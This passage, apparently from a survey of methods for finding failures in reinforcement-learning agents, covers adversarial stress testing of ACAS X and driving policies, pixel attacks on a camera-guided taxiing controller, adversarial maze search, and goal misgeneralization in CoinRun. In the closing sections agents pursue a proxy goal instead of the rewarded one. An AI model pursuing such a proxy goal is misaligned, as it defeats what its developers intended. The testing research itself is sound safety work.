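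Grouping failures gives some idea of how an agent fails but doesn't explain why. Biagiola and Tonella describe one Humanoid fall in which the robot sank steadily and was down after about 70 steps, and another in which it partly recovered around step 120 and fell at about step 200. The same weakness in the policy could have caused both falls, or they could have unrelated causes. *DreamTest* therefore treats its clusters only as a rough substitute for distinct faults.

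### Testing without a training log

None of these predictors is available to a buyer who receives a finished agent without its training log. Lin and colleagues designed Prior Random Testing for testers who know only the task and the allowed range of each setting. It spreads tests as evenly as possible but starts with configurations that a person would expect to be hard.

Suppose a setting can range from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest test. The end of the range, 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes at or near 1. With several settings, finding the emptiest spot exactly would take too long, so the method instead chooses a value for the setting with the widest gap, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values, and then moves to the next setting.

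This procedure tends to try the ends of each range early. In Cart Pole, the ends are also the hard cases, because the cart starts far from the centre or the pole is already tipping over. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be at rest at the bottom of the valley, near the middle of the range. Lin and colleagues therefore rearrange the scale so that the early tests fall in the middle.

The method does not use rewards, although many other test generators do. Lin and colleagues argue that a nearly perfect agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, so its rewards are little help in predicting where it will fail. Rewards can also mislead. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, the agent earns low rewards from some starting conditions in the middle of the range but still lands safely, while its failures lie near a corner of the range.

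Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 runs:

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Best of three reward-guided methods | 1,617 | 567 | 96 | 1,117 |

Rewards helped a lot only on Mountain Car. There, starting states that the agent barely passes surround the failures, so following low rewards leads to them. The human guess was also slightly off, because the failures lay to one side of the valley floor. However, the figure of 96 excludes 2,000 preparatory tests that the reward-guided method needed. With those included, the method took about as many tests as random testing.

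Some of the apparent advantage on Humanoid is probably luck in the 20 runs. The agent failed on 112 of 100,000 random starts, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average, not 1,261. The differences from two of the reward-guided methods were also not statistically significant. The figures can't be compared with those for INDAGO or the world model, because this Humanoid task uses smaller changes to the starting pose and runs for 1,000 steps.

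Prior Random Testing does well on block-shaped failures because these mostly occur where a person would expect difficulty, regardless of which algorithm trained the agent. It finds scattered, point-shaped failures only because it spreads its tests evenly.

An agent can pass a hard task and fail an easier one, as Eniser and colleagues have shown. Lin and colleagues accept this objection and give it as a reason for spreading tests over the whole range. Concentrating tests on known trouble spots can also miss failures. In Cart Pole, one reward-guided method kept returning to failures it had already found and missed a group of failures in which the cart starts near the left end of its range with almost no speed.

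Spreading tests evenly works well with two or four settings, but with Humanoid's 47 it leaves nearly all combinations untested. Trying every combination of just one high and one low value per setting would take about 140 trillion tests.

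## The most likely path to failure in aircraft collision avoidance

Uesato and colleagues, and the later tools for parking, walking and driving agents, set only how an episode starts. That isn't enough for two aircraft on converging courses, because whether they collide depends largely on what both pilots do over the next 40 seconds. In adaptive stress testing, the tester chooses events throughout the episode and searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure.

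In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. They gave their findings to the team developing ACAS X. In 2018 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted the system as the successor to the existing one, TCAS.

### How ACAS X chooses its instructions

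The designers of ACAS X computed its decision rule in advance instead of having the system learn one by trial and error. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

The version for airliners describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction and the time left until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The designers divided these quantities into a finite number of combinations. They gave a large penalty to collisions and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer then calculated the expected total penalty of each possible instruction, working backward from the last moment before a collision and using the results for each moment to calculate those for the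 moment before. The result is a large table, in which the system looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty during flight.

This table is still a policy, since it maps observations to actions. Reinforcement learning also seeks the highest expected total reward, but estimates it from trial episodes instead of computing it from an explicit model. This difference doesn't matter to a tester who never looks inside the policy. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, but they could feed it sensor readings and read its instructions. A tester can do the same with a neural network.

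Lee and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the standard definition of a near mid-air collision. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had simulated about 6 million random encounters and measured about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters for ACAS X and 2.2 for TCAS. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how the remaining near collisions happen.

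### What each disturbance costs

Finding some failure is often easy. For example, a simulated car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, but the developer learns little from this. The search should therefore favor likely failures.

A disturbance is a random event in the simulator that the tester can choose. In the ACAS X study, the disturbances were the pilots' changes in speed, turn and climb when they were not following an instruction. The probability of each change came from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, which Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar recordings of American airspace.

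If the disturbances are independent, the likelihood of a whole path is the product of their probabilities. Lee and colleagues turned the search for the likeliest failure into a reinforcement learning problem, in which an adversary picks the disturbances and receives this reward:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The episode ends in a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus of zero or more |
| The episode ends without a failure | −d, where d is how far the episode came from failing |
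| Any earlier step | log p(x given s), the log-probability of disturbance x in state s |

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each disturbance adds a penalty, and rarer disturbances add larger ones. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one.

Suppose one path to a collision needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.01 each, another needs six with a probability of 0.3 each, and nothing else in either episode is unusual. The negative natural logarithm of the probability is 4.6 for each disturbance on the first path and about 1.2 for each on the second, which adds up to 9.2 and 7.2. The lower total means a higher probability, about 0.0007 for the second path compared with 0.0001 for the first. The second path is therefore about seven times as likely, although it needs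 more disturbances.

The rewards at the end of the episode must outweigh these penalties. If a harmless episode has a total penalty of 2 and the failure with the smallest penalty has 7.2, causing that failure gives the adversary a higher total reward only if R_E + d is greater than 5.2. Otherwise it learns not to disturb the aircraft. The miss distance d also gives partial credit for near misses. If one path brings the aircraft within 700 feet of each other and another within 3,000, neither is a failure, but the first gets more credit, so the adversary can learn to build on it.

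### Searching a simulator with a hidden state

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It normally returns to promising positions and tries new moves from there. They couldn't save or restore the internal state of ACAS X, so they controlled the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator will produce. Replaying the same seeds from the start always leads back to the same point in the simulation.

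The tree begins empty, and each branch is a seed for one time step. The search repeats these steps:

1. Start the encounter again and follow the tree. At each point, either try a new seed or reuse an old one. A point visited N times may have about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, which is 25 after 100 visits.
2. When reusing a seed, take the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average return after that seed, n is how often the search has tried it from this point and c is a constant. The square root gives rarely tried seeds another chance.
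3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the path if its return is the best so far.

New seeds make the simulator draw disturbances with their natural probabilities. The search only selects which of these random draws to build on, so it doesn't have to generate manoeuvres itself.

### The near collisions

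In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with starting positions likely to lead to a near collision. They ran 2,000 simulations of each encounter, with up to 50 time steps per simulation, and found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near collisions.

In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a simulated pilot to climb, but the pilot took five seconds to respond. During that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time to avoid a near collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

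Other failures involved a fast turn combined with a steep descent, a pilot who at first flew against the instruction, or a sudden climb or dive just as the aircraft were about to pass. Most had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged many of them extremely unlikely in real operation.

They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near collisions in 25. Some of these looked much more like a systematic failure. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft sends the other a message about which way not to go. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In these encounters all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three got the same instruction and closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The fault lay in the coordination rule and did not depend on one strange manoeuvre.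 The ACAS X developers already knew about it, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

The 18% and 25% are the shares of encounters in which the search found a failure. They are not failure rates, because the starting positions were risky and each search tried a thousand or more continuations. The other encounters are not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

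### Failures that the other system avoids

A developer replacing one system with another also wants to know where the new one performs worse. Lee and colleagues built a differential version of the method, which runs two copies of the simulator side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The adversary earns the usual reward for making the tested system fail, but loses R_E if the other system fails too. If the other system stays safe, the adversary earns a reward equal to that system's miss distance. The total reward also includes the log-probabilities of both paths.

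They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a failure | 10 | 22 |
| Failing paths | 28 | 39 |

It is better to compare encounters than paths, since several paths from one encounter may be nearly the same. But if the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about one time in 20. The millions of random encounters are stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

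The differential search is more useful for showing where ACAS X performs worse than TCAS. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both aircraft early enough, but ACAS X left too little time to level off. Some of the failures that occurred only with TCAS came from reversed instructions. In one encounter, the pilots responded late to each reversal, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision.

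Lee and colleagues suggest using the same technique to compare a new version of a system with the old one. A team that retrains a policy could use it to look for failures that the earlier policy didn't have.

### When there is no sign of a near miss

The search is much harder without a useful miss distance. If every harmless episode earns the same penalty, the adversary learns nothing about failure until it happens to cause one. Until then, its reward varies only with the penalty for unlikely disturbances, which trains it to choose likely ones. A reliable system seldom fails under likely disturbances, so this penalty steers the search away from failures.

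Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, studied the problem with a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. Koren and Kochenderfer compared tree search, an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning, and Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards.

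Go-Explore keeps an archive of the points it has reached in a simulation. It picks one, favouring those that look promising or have seldom been tried, replays the disturbances that led there, and then explores from that point at random. The original algorithm identifies each point by the state of the game. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used the time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so their version didn't need access to the simulator's state.

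| Scenario | Time steps | Distance to the pedestrian rewarded | Methods that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | Yes | All three |
| Medium | 50 | No | Tree search and Go-Explore |
| Hard | 100 | No | Go-Explore |

Go-Explore was good at finding collisions but poor at finding likely ones. Its best collision in the easy scenario was the least likely of those found by the three methods, and in the medium scenario tree search found a more likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second stage, the backwards algorithm, which trains an adversary starting from the last step of a known failure, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. This made the failures from all three methods more likely, though it also used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches.

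### An aircraft that steers by camera

If a policy's input is camera images, the adversary might have to choose a change to every pixel. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduces this choice to a single number. The neural network in the study, trained on labelled pictures rather than by reinforcement learning, steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using pictures taken once a second. In 400 random test runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

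The network received a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. At each step, the adversary chose only how much any pixel could change and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a program for analysing neural networks, then computed which pixel changes within that limit would move the steering furthest in that direction. This requires the network's weights, so the method is no longer black-box.

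When no pixel could change by more than 2% of the brightness range, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. At 3.5%, the search drove the aircraft off the taxiway by steering it right and then sharply left. Pushing steadily in one direction was not enough. When Julian and colleagues instead took the most effective of 5,000 random image changes at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline.

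The researchers noticed that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, and that the network was easier to mislead there. To check, they replayed the adversary's policy from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway when it did not, which showed that the original odd path came from a systematic weakness.

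Their likelihood scores use probability densities, so comparisons between paths of different lengths depend on the unit of measurement. With changes of 4%, the aircraft left the taxiway in 11 steps, for a log-likelihood of −98. With changes of 2.8%, it took 26 steps, for −126. These published figures fit a bell curve measured in standard deviations of 0.01, and they make the stronger disturbances appear more likely. In units of pixel brightness, each step would score about 4.6 higher, giving −47 and −6 and reversing the order. This problem doesn't arise when paths have equal length, or when disturbances have true probabilities, as in the example with 0.01 and 0.3.

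The model also calculates a disturbance's probability only from its size. Ordinary camera noise would almost never form the exact pattern that misleads the network most, so the real probability of such a path is far lower than the model's estimate.

### Learned drivers and a commercial truck

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a motorway driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary chose among five actions for each of the eight nearest cars, giving 390,625 combinations per step. Because nobody had a good model of how likely each combination was, they replaced the likelihood reward with a neural network's estimate of how dangerous a person would judge the situation to be, combined with the distance to the car ahead. In one traffic set-up, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures was 32%,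 up from 21% when the reward used distance alone. These failures show more dangerous driving, but they are no longer the most likely ones.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, object that the pedestrian was to blame for most collisions found by an earlier study of adaptive stress testing. Their adversary drove the car in front of the tested one, and they limited its speed and acceleration instead of penalising unlikely behaviour. They tested one policy trained by reinforcement learning and another trained to imitate a driver, neither of which had crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests. In 50,000 adversarial episodes each, the reinforcement learning policy had 16 collisions and the imitation policy had 11,227. The imitation policy kept accelerating to close a gap even when the car in front was braking.

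Adaptive stress testing has since been applied to flight management systems and language models, according to Katz and colleagues, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) used it to test a commercial self-driving truck's planning software, which uses rules and route optimisation rather than a learned policy. A trained adversary added errors to the perceived position of a car cutting in. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes, while random errors caused none in 2,000.

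However, most of the collisions the adversary caused were similar, and they were not the most likely ones. Another method, which trains a generative model to produce failures, caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied and had much higher likelihoods. The adversary had also added errors to the right that didn't contribute to the crash, and every needless disturbance makes a path less likely. A tester therefore can't assume that the search has found the most likely path to failure, even though that is its aim.

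### What the simulator leaves out

In the ACAS X study, every simulated pilot obeyed each instruction perfectly after a fixed delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting TCAS instruction. Searching this simulator could not have produced that accident, because none of the simulator's disturbances makes a pilot keep ignoring the system.

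The simulator can also make failures look too likely. Real pilots receive a traffic warning before they receive an instruction, which makes a sudden climb or dive towards the other aircraft less probable. Lee and colleagues did not model this effect, and they say such manoeuvres are even rarer than their figures suggest. The figures also leave out the probability of the starting position. In one near collision, the aircraft began in positions they might never reach in normal flight.

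Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would allow, so they didn't have to measure real ones. A sensor that meets the requirement should then do no worse than in the tests. But the likelihood of a path under this assumption is not the same as the probability of it occurring on the road.

Even with a perfect simulator, we can infer little about the failure rate from the most likely path to failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe this path as the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures. Suppose the most likely path has a probability of 0.0007, and 1,000 other paths to failure each have a probability of 0.00001. The failure rate is then 0.0107, about 15 times the probability of the most likely path. Those 1,000 paths might all come from one systematic weakness that the most likely path doesn't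 involve.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a system is safe. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but only under the assumptions of a mathematical model. Lee and colleagues point out that its users often have to simplify that model or check only part of the system, because checking a large system exhaustively takes too much computation.

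## Maze layouts that defeat navigation agents

In the ACAS X study, the tester could change only how the aircraft flew, but a tester of indoor navigation agents can also change the layout of the building. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, with agents that search for a goal in a 3D maze using only a first-person view. A program generates the mazes, and such agents match human performance on average. The team suspected that the program generated some kinds of maze so much more often than others that agents never learned to handle the rare ones.

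Ruderman presented the results at a 2019 workshop. Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that another speaker, Ian Goodfellow, urged researchers to look beyond tiny changes to an input, then the usual way of fooling a neural network. Moving a wall is a much larger change that could easily occur in a real building.

### Searching over walls

A wall is either there or not, and the simulator provides no formula for how a wall affects the agent's reward. The tester therefore can't use gradients to choose which wall to move. Kohli and colleagues describe a derivative-free search, which needs only the results of test runs and looks for the maze with the lowest expected reward. Such a search can go as follows:

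1. Generate some mazes in the usual way, run the agent several times in each and keep the maze with the lowest average reward.
2. Make copies of that maze and change a few walls in each copy.
3. Run the agent several times in every copy and keep the worst one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the agent almost never reaches the goal.

The tester has to reject any maze in which walls seal off the goal, or the search will soon produce nothing but impossible mazes. A route-finding program can check whether the goal is reachable without running the agent.

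Repeated runs let the search measure progress toward a failure, much as the miss distance did for the aircraft. It is better to continue from a maze where the agent succeeds in seven of ten runs than from one where it succeeds in nine. The search needs no training log or predictor, but every comparison requires running real episodes.

A search for difficult mazes can also select one where the agent was merely unlucky. Suppose an agent has the same 90% chance of success in every maze, and a tester runs it ten times in each of 100 mazes. There is a 72% chance that at least one maze will show six successes or fewer. The tester should therefore run the agent again in the selected maze and report only the new results.

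### Simple mazes that look strange to the agent

The search found mazes in which the agents failed systematically, almost never reaching the goal. According to Kohli and colleagues, random sampling almost never finds such mazes.

Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. The agents still failed at a high rate after the researchers removed many of the walls, so it is unlikely that the mazes were just too hard. Removing walls also helps with diagnosis, just as shortening a faulty input helps programmers find a bug. Any wall that the tester can remove without ending the failure is not needed to explain it.

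A maze that is simple for a person can still be very rare in the agent's training. A generator that has 40 places for a wall, and fills each with a 50% chance, will produce a maze with five walls or fewer about once in 1.4 million attempts. An agent trained on a million of these mazes may never have crossed a large open space.

Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) describes an agent that was trained in rooms with randomly placed obstacles and could not find the goal in Four Rooms, a standard test in which walls divide the space into four. Random placement could have produced those walls but was unlikely to, so the agent had never learned to walk around them.

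### Why different agents fail in the same mazes

Ruderman and colleagues also ran other agents in the mazes they had found. The failures transferred, even to agents with very different network architectures, which suggests that the cause was not an accident in one network's training.

A gap in the training mazes would explain why failures transfer between agents, since all of them would have missed the same experience. Lin and colleagues found that agents trained with eight different algorithms also failed in similar places in simpler tasks.

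But failures do not always transfer. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied robots that navigate without a map. A verification tool identified inputs that led one trained network to act unsafely. Networks trained in the same way from different random seeds did not collide more often near those inputs. A likely reason for the difference is that such an input depends on the exact weights of one network, while an agent in a maze sees a long series of views and has to keep going wrong to miss the goal.

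Networks can also have the same weakness even when their training didn't have the same gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found that policies for Atari games were highly sensitive to some of the same changes in the image, even when researchers had trained one of them to resist such changes. Maze agents with different architectures might likewise misread the same kind of view.

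The three explanations predict different results:

| Experiment in the failing mazes | Gap in the training mazes | Weakness common to such networks | Accident in one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same generator, new random seed | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Very different architecture, same generator | Fails | May pass or fail | Passes |
| Same architecture, generator that often makes similar mazes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

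The transfer results rule out a quirk of one network and favour a gap in the training mazes. Changing the maze generator would be the most informative experiment, because only that can distinguish such a gap from a weakness that all the networks share. Measuring how often the original generator makes mazes like those where the agents fail would also help, because if such mazes are common, lack of practice can't explain the failures.

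The new generator must do more than repeat the failing mazes, because agents can memorise them. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes. The best agents in every group earned the highest possible reward in their training mazes, but the fewer mazes they had trained on, the worse they did in new ones. Those trained on only ten did badly in all new mazes. Agents could even memorise which objects to collect when the researchers assigned rewards at random, leaving no rule to learn.

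A developer who adds failing mazes to the training set should test the agent on new mazes of the same kind. The developer should also search again for other failures, because a retrained agent may still lose to a new attack, as KataGo did.

### Turning failures into measurable weaknesses

Generating more mazes of the same kind as a failing one requires defining what they should have in common, which is hard to tell from the failing maze alone. The agent may have trouble with long corridors, open spaces or goals hidden behind corners, or it may be heading for something other than the goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

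In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues at the University of North Carolina describe WEDGE, a method that looks for such descriptions automatically. They tested it on agents that must find a given type of object, such as a laptop, in a simulated house. WEDGE first runs the agent on a set of episodes and records dozens of measurements for each, such as the number of rooms, the length of the shortest route and how far along that route the object first comes into view.

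A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the measurements for 15 successes and 15 failures and proposes features that might explain the difference. It has to write each feature as a short Python function that returns a number. One feature it proposed was the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest route that the agent must cover before the object comes into view. If the route is 12 metres long and the object first appears after 9 metres, the ratio is 0.75.

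The language model's explanation may be wrong, so WEDGE checks each feature against all the recorded episodes. A feature has to pass four tests in order:

- **Coverage:** The function works for at least 95% of episodes and does not always return the same number.
- **Non-redundancy:** Its rank correlation with every feature already accepted is below 0.85, where 1 would mean that both put the episodes in the same order.
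- **Predictiveness:** The success rates in the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest differ by at least 10 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant. WEDGE also sets the boundaries between the thirds using a random 70% of the episodes. In the other 30%, the gap must have the same direction and be at least 5 points.
- **Incremental value:** Adding the feature to a simple statistical model must improve its ability to rank successes above failures. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, has to rise by at least 0.01.

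The check on the remaining 30% is weaker than it sounds, because those episodes also counted towards the 10-point gap. Newly generated houses would be a more independent check.

These are the weaknesses that passed:

| Agent | How it learned to navigate | Weakness | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Reinforcement learning in generated houses | Object visible from few places in its room | 28.5 points |
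| | | In such rooms, object not visible from a doorway | 22.5 points |
| Uni-NaVid | Training on scanned buildings | High blind-path ratio | 37.3 points |
| | | Route passes through many rooms | 34.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No special training, only written instructions | High blind-path ratio | 37.6 points |

Only DD-PPO, named after the algorithm that trained it, is a reinforcement learning agent. The other results show that the method works on other kinds of agents, but they are not evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

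Uni-NaVid and Gemini have the same main weakness, although they learned in different ways. Neither trained on the generated houses, so a gap in the house generator can't explain it. Long routes with no sight of the object may simply be harder for any agent. But DD-PPO's main weakness is different, which suggests that the features describe more than the difficulty of the task.

A gap in success rates doesn't establish a cause. DD-PPO might struggle with small objects because their size makes them harder to see, rather than because furniture hides them. A tester could check by moving the same object around the same room, which is also how WEDGE makes new training episodes for DD-PPO.

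### Training on the weakness

WEDGE takes the feature with the largest gap and generates episodes with values of that feature in the range where the agent does poorly. It can move the object, change the starting point or build a new house. It then runs the agent five times in each episode and keeps the episodes with two or three successes. The agent has little left to learn from an episode it always solves, and if it fails every time, further training on that episode rarely produces a success to learn from.

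For DD-PPO, Zhang and colleagues generated 4,215 object placements in 2,400 houses and kept 668. They mixed these with the original training episodes and continued reinforcement learning for 10 million steps. For comparison, they gave other copies of each agent the same amount of new material, chosen either at random or from episodes that the agent found hard. Uni-NaVid trained further on its own successful runs, while Gemini received worked examples in its instructions. These are the success rates in generated houses:

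| | DD-PPO | Uni-NaVid | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82.1% | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Random material | 82.3% | 46.6% | 40.7% |
| Hard material | 82.4% | 53.1% | 41.8% |
| WEDGE, one round | 85.4% | 54.5% | 43.7% |
| WEDGE, two rounds | 85.6% | 55.7% | 44.3% |

DD-PPO's failures fell by about a fifth. With 1,550 test episodes, a gain of more than 3 points is unlikely to be luck, although the difference between one round and two is small enough that it could be. The gain was largest for small objects that are hard to see, such as bowls and alarm clocks, as one would expect if the diagnosis was right. But low visibility was still the agent's main weakness after the first round.

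The gains for the other two agents are less certain because they were tested on fewer episodes, only 300 for Gemini. Uni-NaVid also improved from 69.2% to 73.4% in 1,000 episodes in scanned buildings, which were not used in the diagnosis. After one round, Gemini's main weakness became finding objects in small rooms of large houses, so a developer has to repeat the diagnosis after each repair.

WEDGE's rule of keeping layouts where the agent succeeds two or three times out of five makes training efficient, but it leaves out the most systematic failures. An agent with a 2% chance of success in a layout will meet the rule only about 0.4% of the time. WEDGE would therefore discard nearly all layouts like the mazes of Ruderman and colleagues, where the agent almost always fails.

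### Examples and classes

A maze in which the agent fails is proof that the agent can fail, and anyone with the simulator can confirm it, but it gives little indication of which other mazes will cause failures. A feature such as visibility can be measured in layouts that nobody has tested. Someone planning to use DD-PPO in a particular house could calculate how visible the objects there are before running the agent. However, the feature only shows where failures are more common, and the agent may still succeed in most episodes there.

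WEDGE also can't describe rare failures. A 10-point gap between one third of the episodes and another requires the weakness to account for extra failures in at least 3.3% of all episodes. A layout that occurs once in 1,000 episodes and always defeats the agent would change the gap by no more than 0.3 points. DD-PPO failed in nearly 18% of its episodes, so there were plenty of common failures to find. For an agent that seldom fails, a tester would first need a search like that of Ruderman and colleagues to collect failing layouts.

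The tester could then look for a feature that these layouts share, such as having few walls, and generate new mazes with that feature. If the agent fails in most of them, the feature describes a class of failures. Otherwise, the tester has probably picked the wrong feature.

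## The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the goal, whereas Ruderman and colleagues had moved the walls of a maze. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

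The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at DeepMind repeated the experiment. In hand-picked videos on the paper's companion website, the agent reaches the end without the coin and gets no reward before the episode times out.

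### A wrong goal, pursued with skill

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a second character often showed it the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the helpful character with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that character skilfully, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

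"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the network need not contain anything that represents a goal. Langosco and colleagues made this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. They calculate the path's average probability under policies that pursue many possible goals, then under many arbitrary rules that link what the agent sees to what it does. If the first average is higher and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. In tests on scripted paths in a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that wandered after a change of starting point had 6.7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

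### Why new levels from the same generator don't help

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. A level with the coin at the right-hand end is non-distinguishing because the best way to reach the end is also the best way to reach the coin.

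The 100,000 training levels varied greatly in their obstacles, which is how the agent became skilful, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. New levels from the same generator also place it there, so a developer can't detect the wrong goal from the average score, however many levels they test.

### Changing one coincidence at a time

A tester therefore has to break the coincidence deliberately:

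1. List the features that accompanied the reward throughout training, such as the coin's position, colour and shape.
2. Make levels that change one of these features and leave the rest alone.
3. Check that the changed levels are no harder than the originals.
4. Run the agent and record its skill and its goal separately. In CoinRun, this means recording whether it dies or gets stuck, and whether it reaches the end without the coin.
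5. Compare the result with what an agent that ignored the goal would achieve by accident.

Langosco and colleagues made such changes in four environments:

| Environment | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually past the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
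| Maze, second version | Goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half of the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

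The accidental rate in step 5 matters because a character running to the right will sometimes touch the coin by chance. Langosco and colleagues measured this rate with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin still influenced it a little. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, which averaged ten training runs, the agents scored almost the same whether or not they could see the coin.

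Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing it. The agent might instead have been heading right, or towards the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence didn't change them. Someone who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

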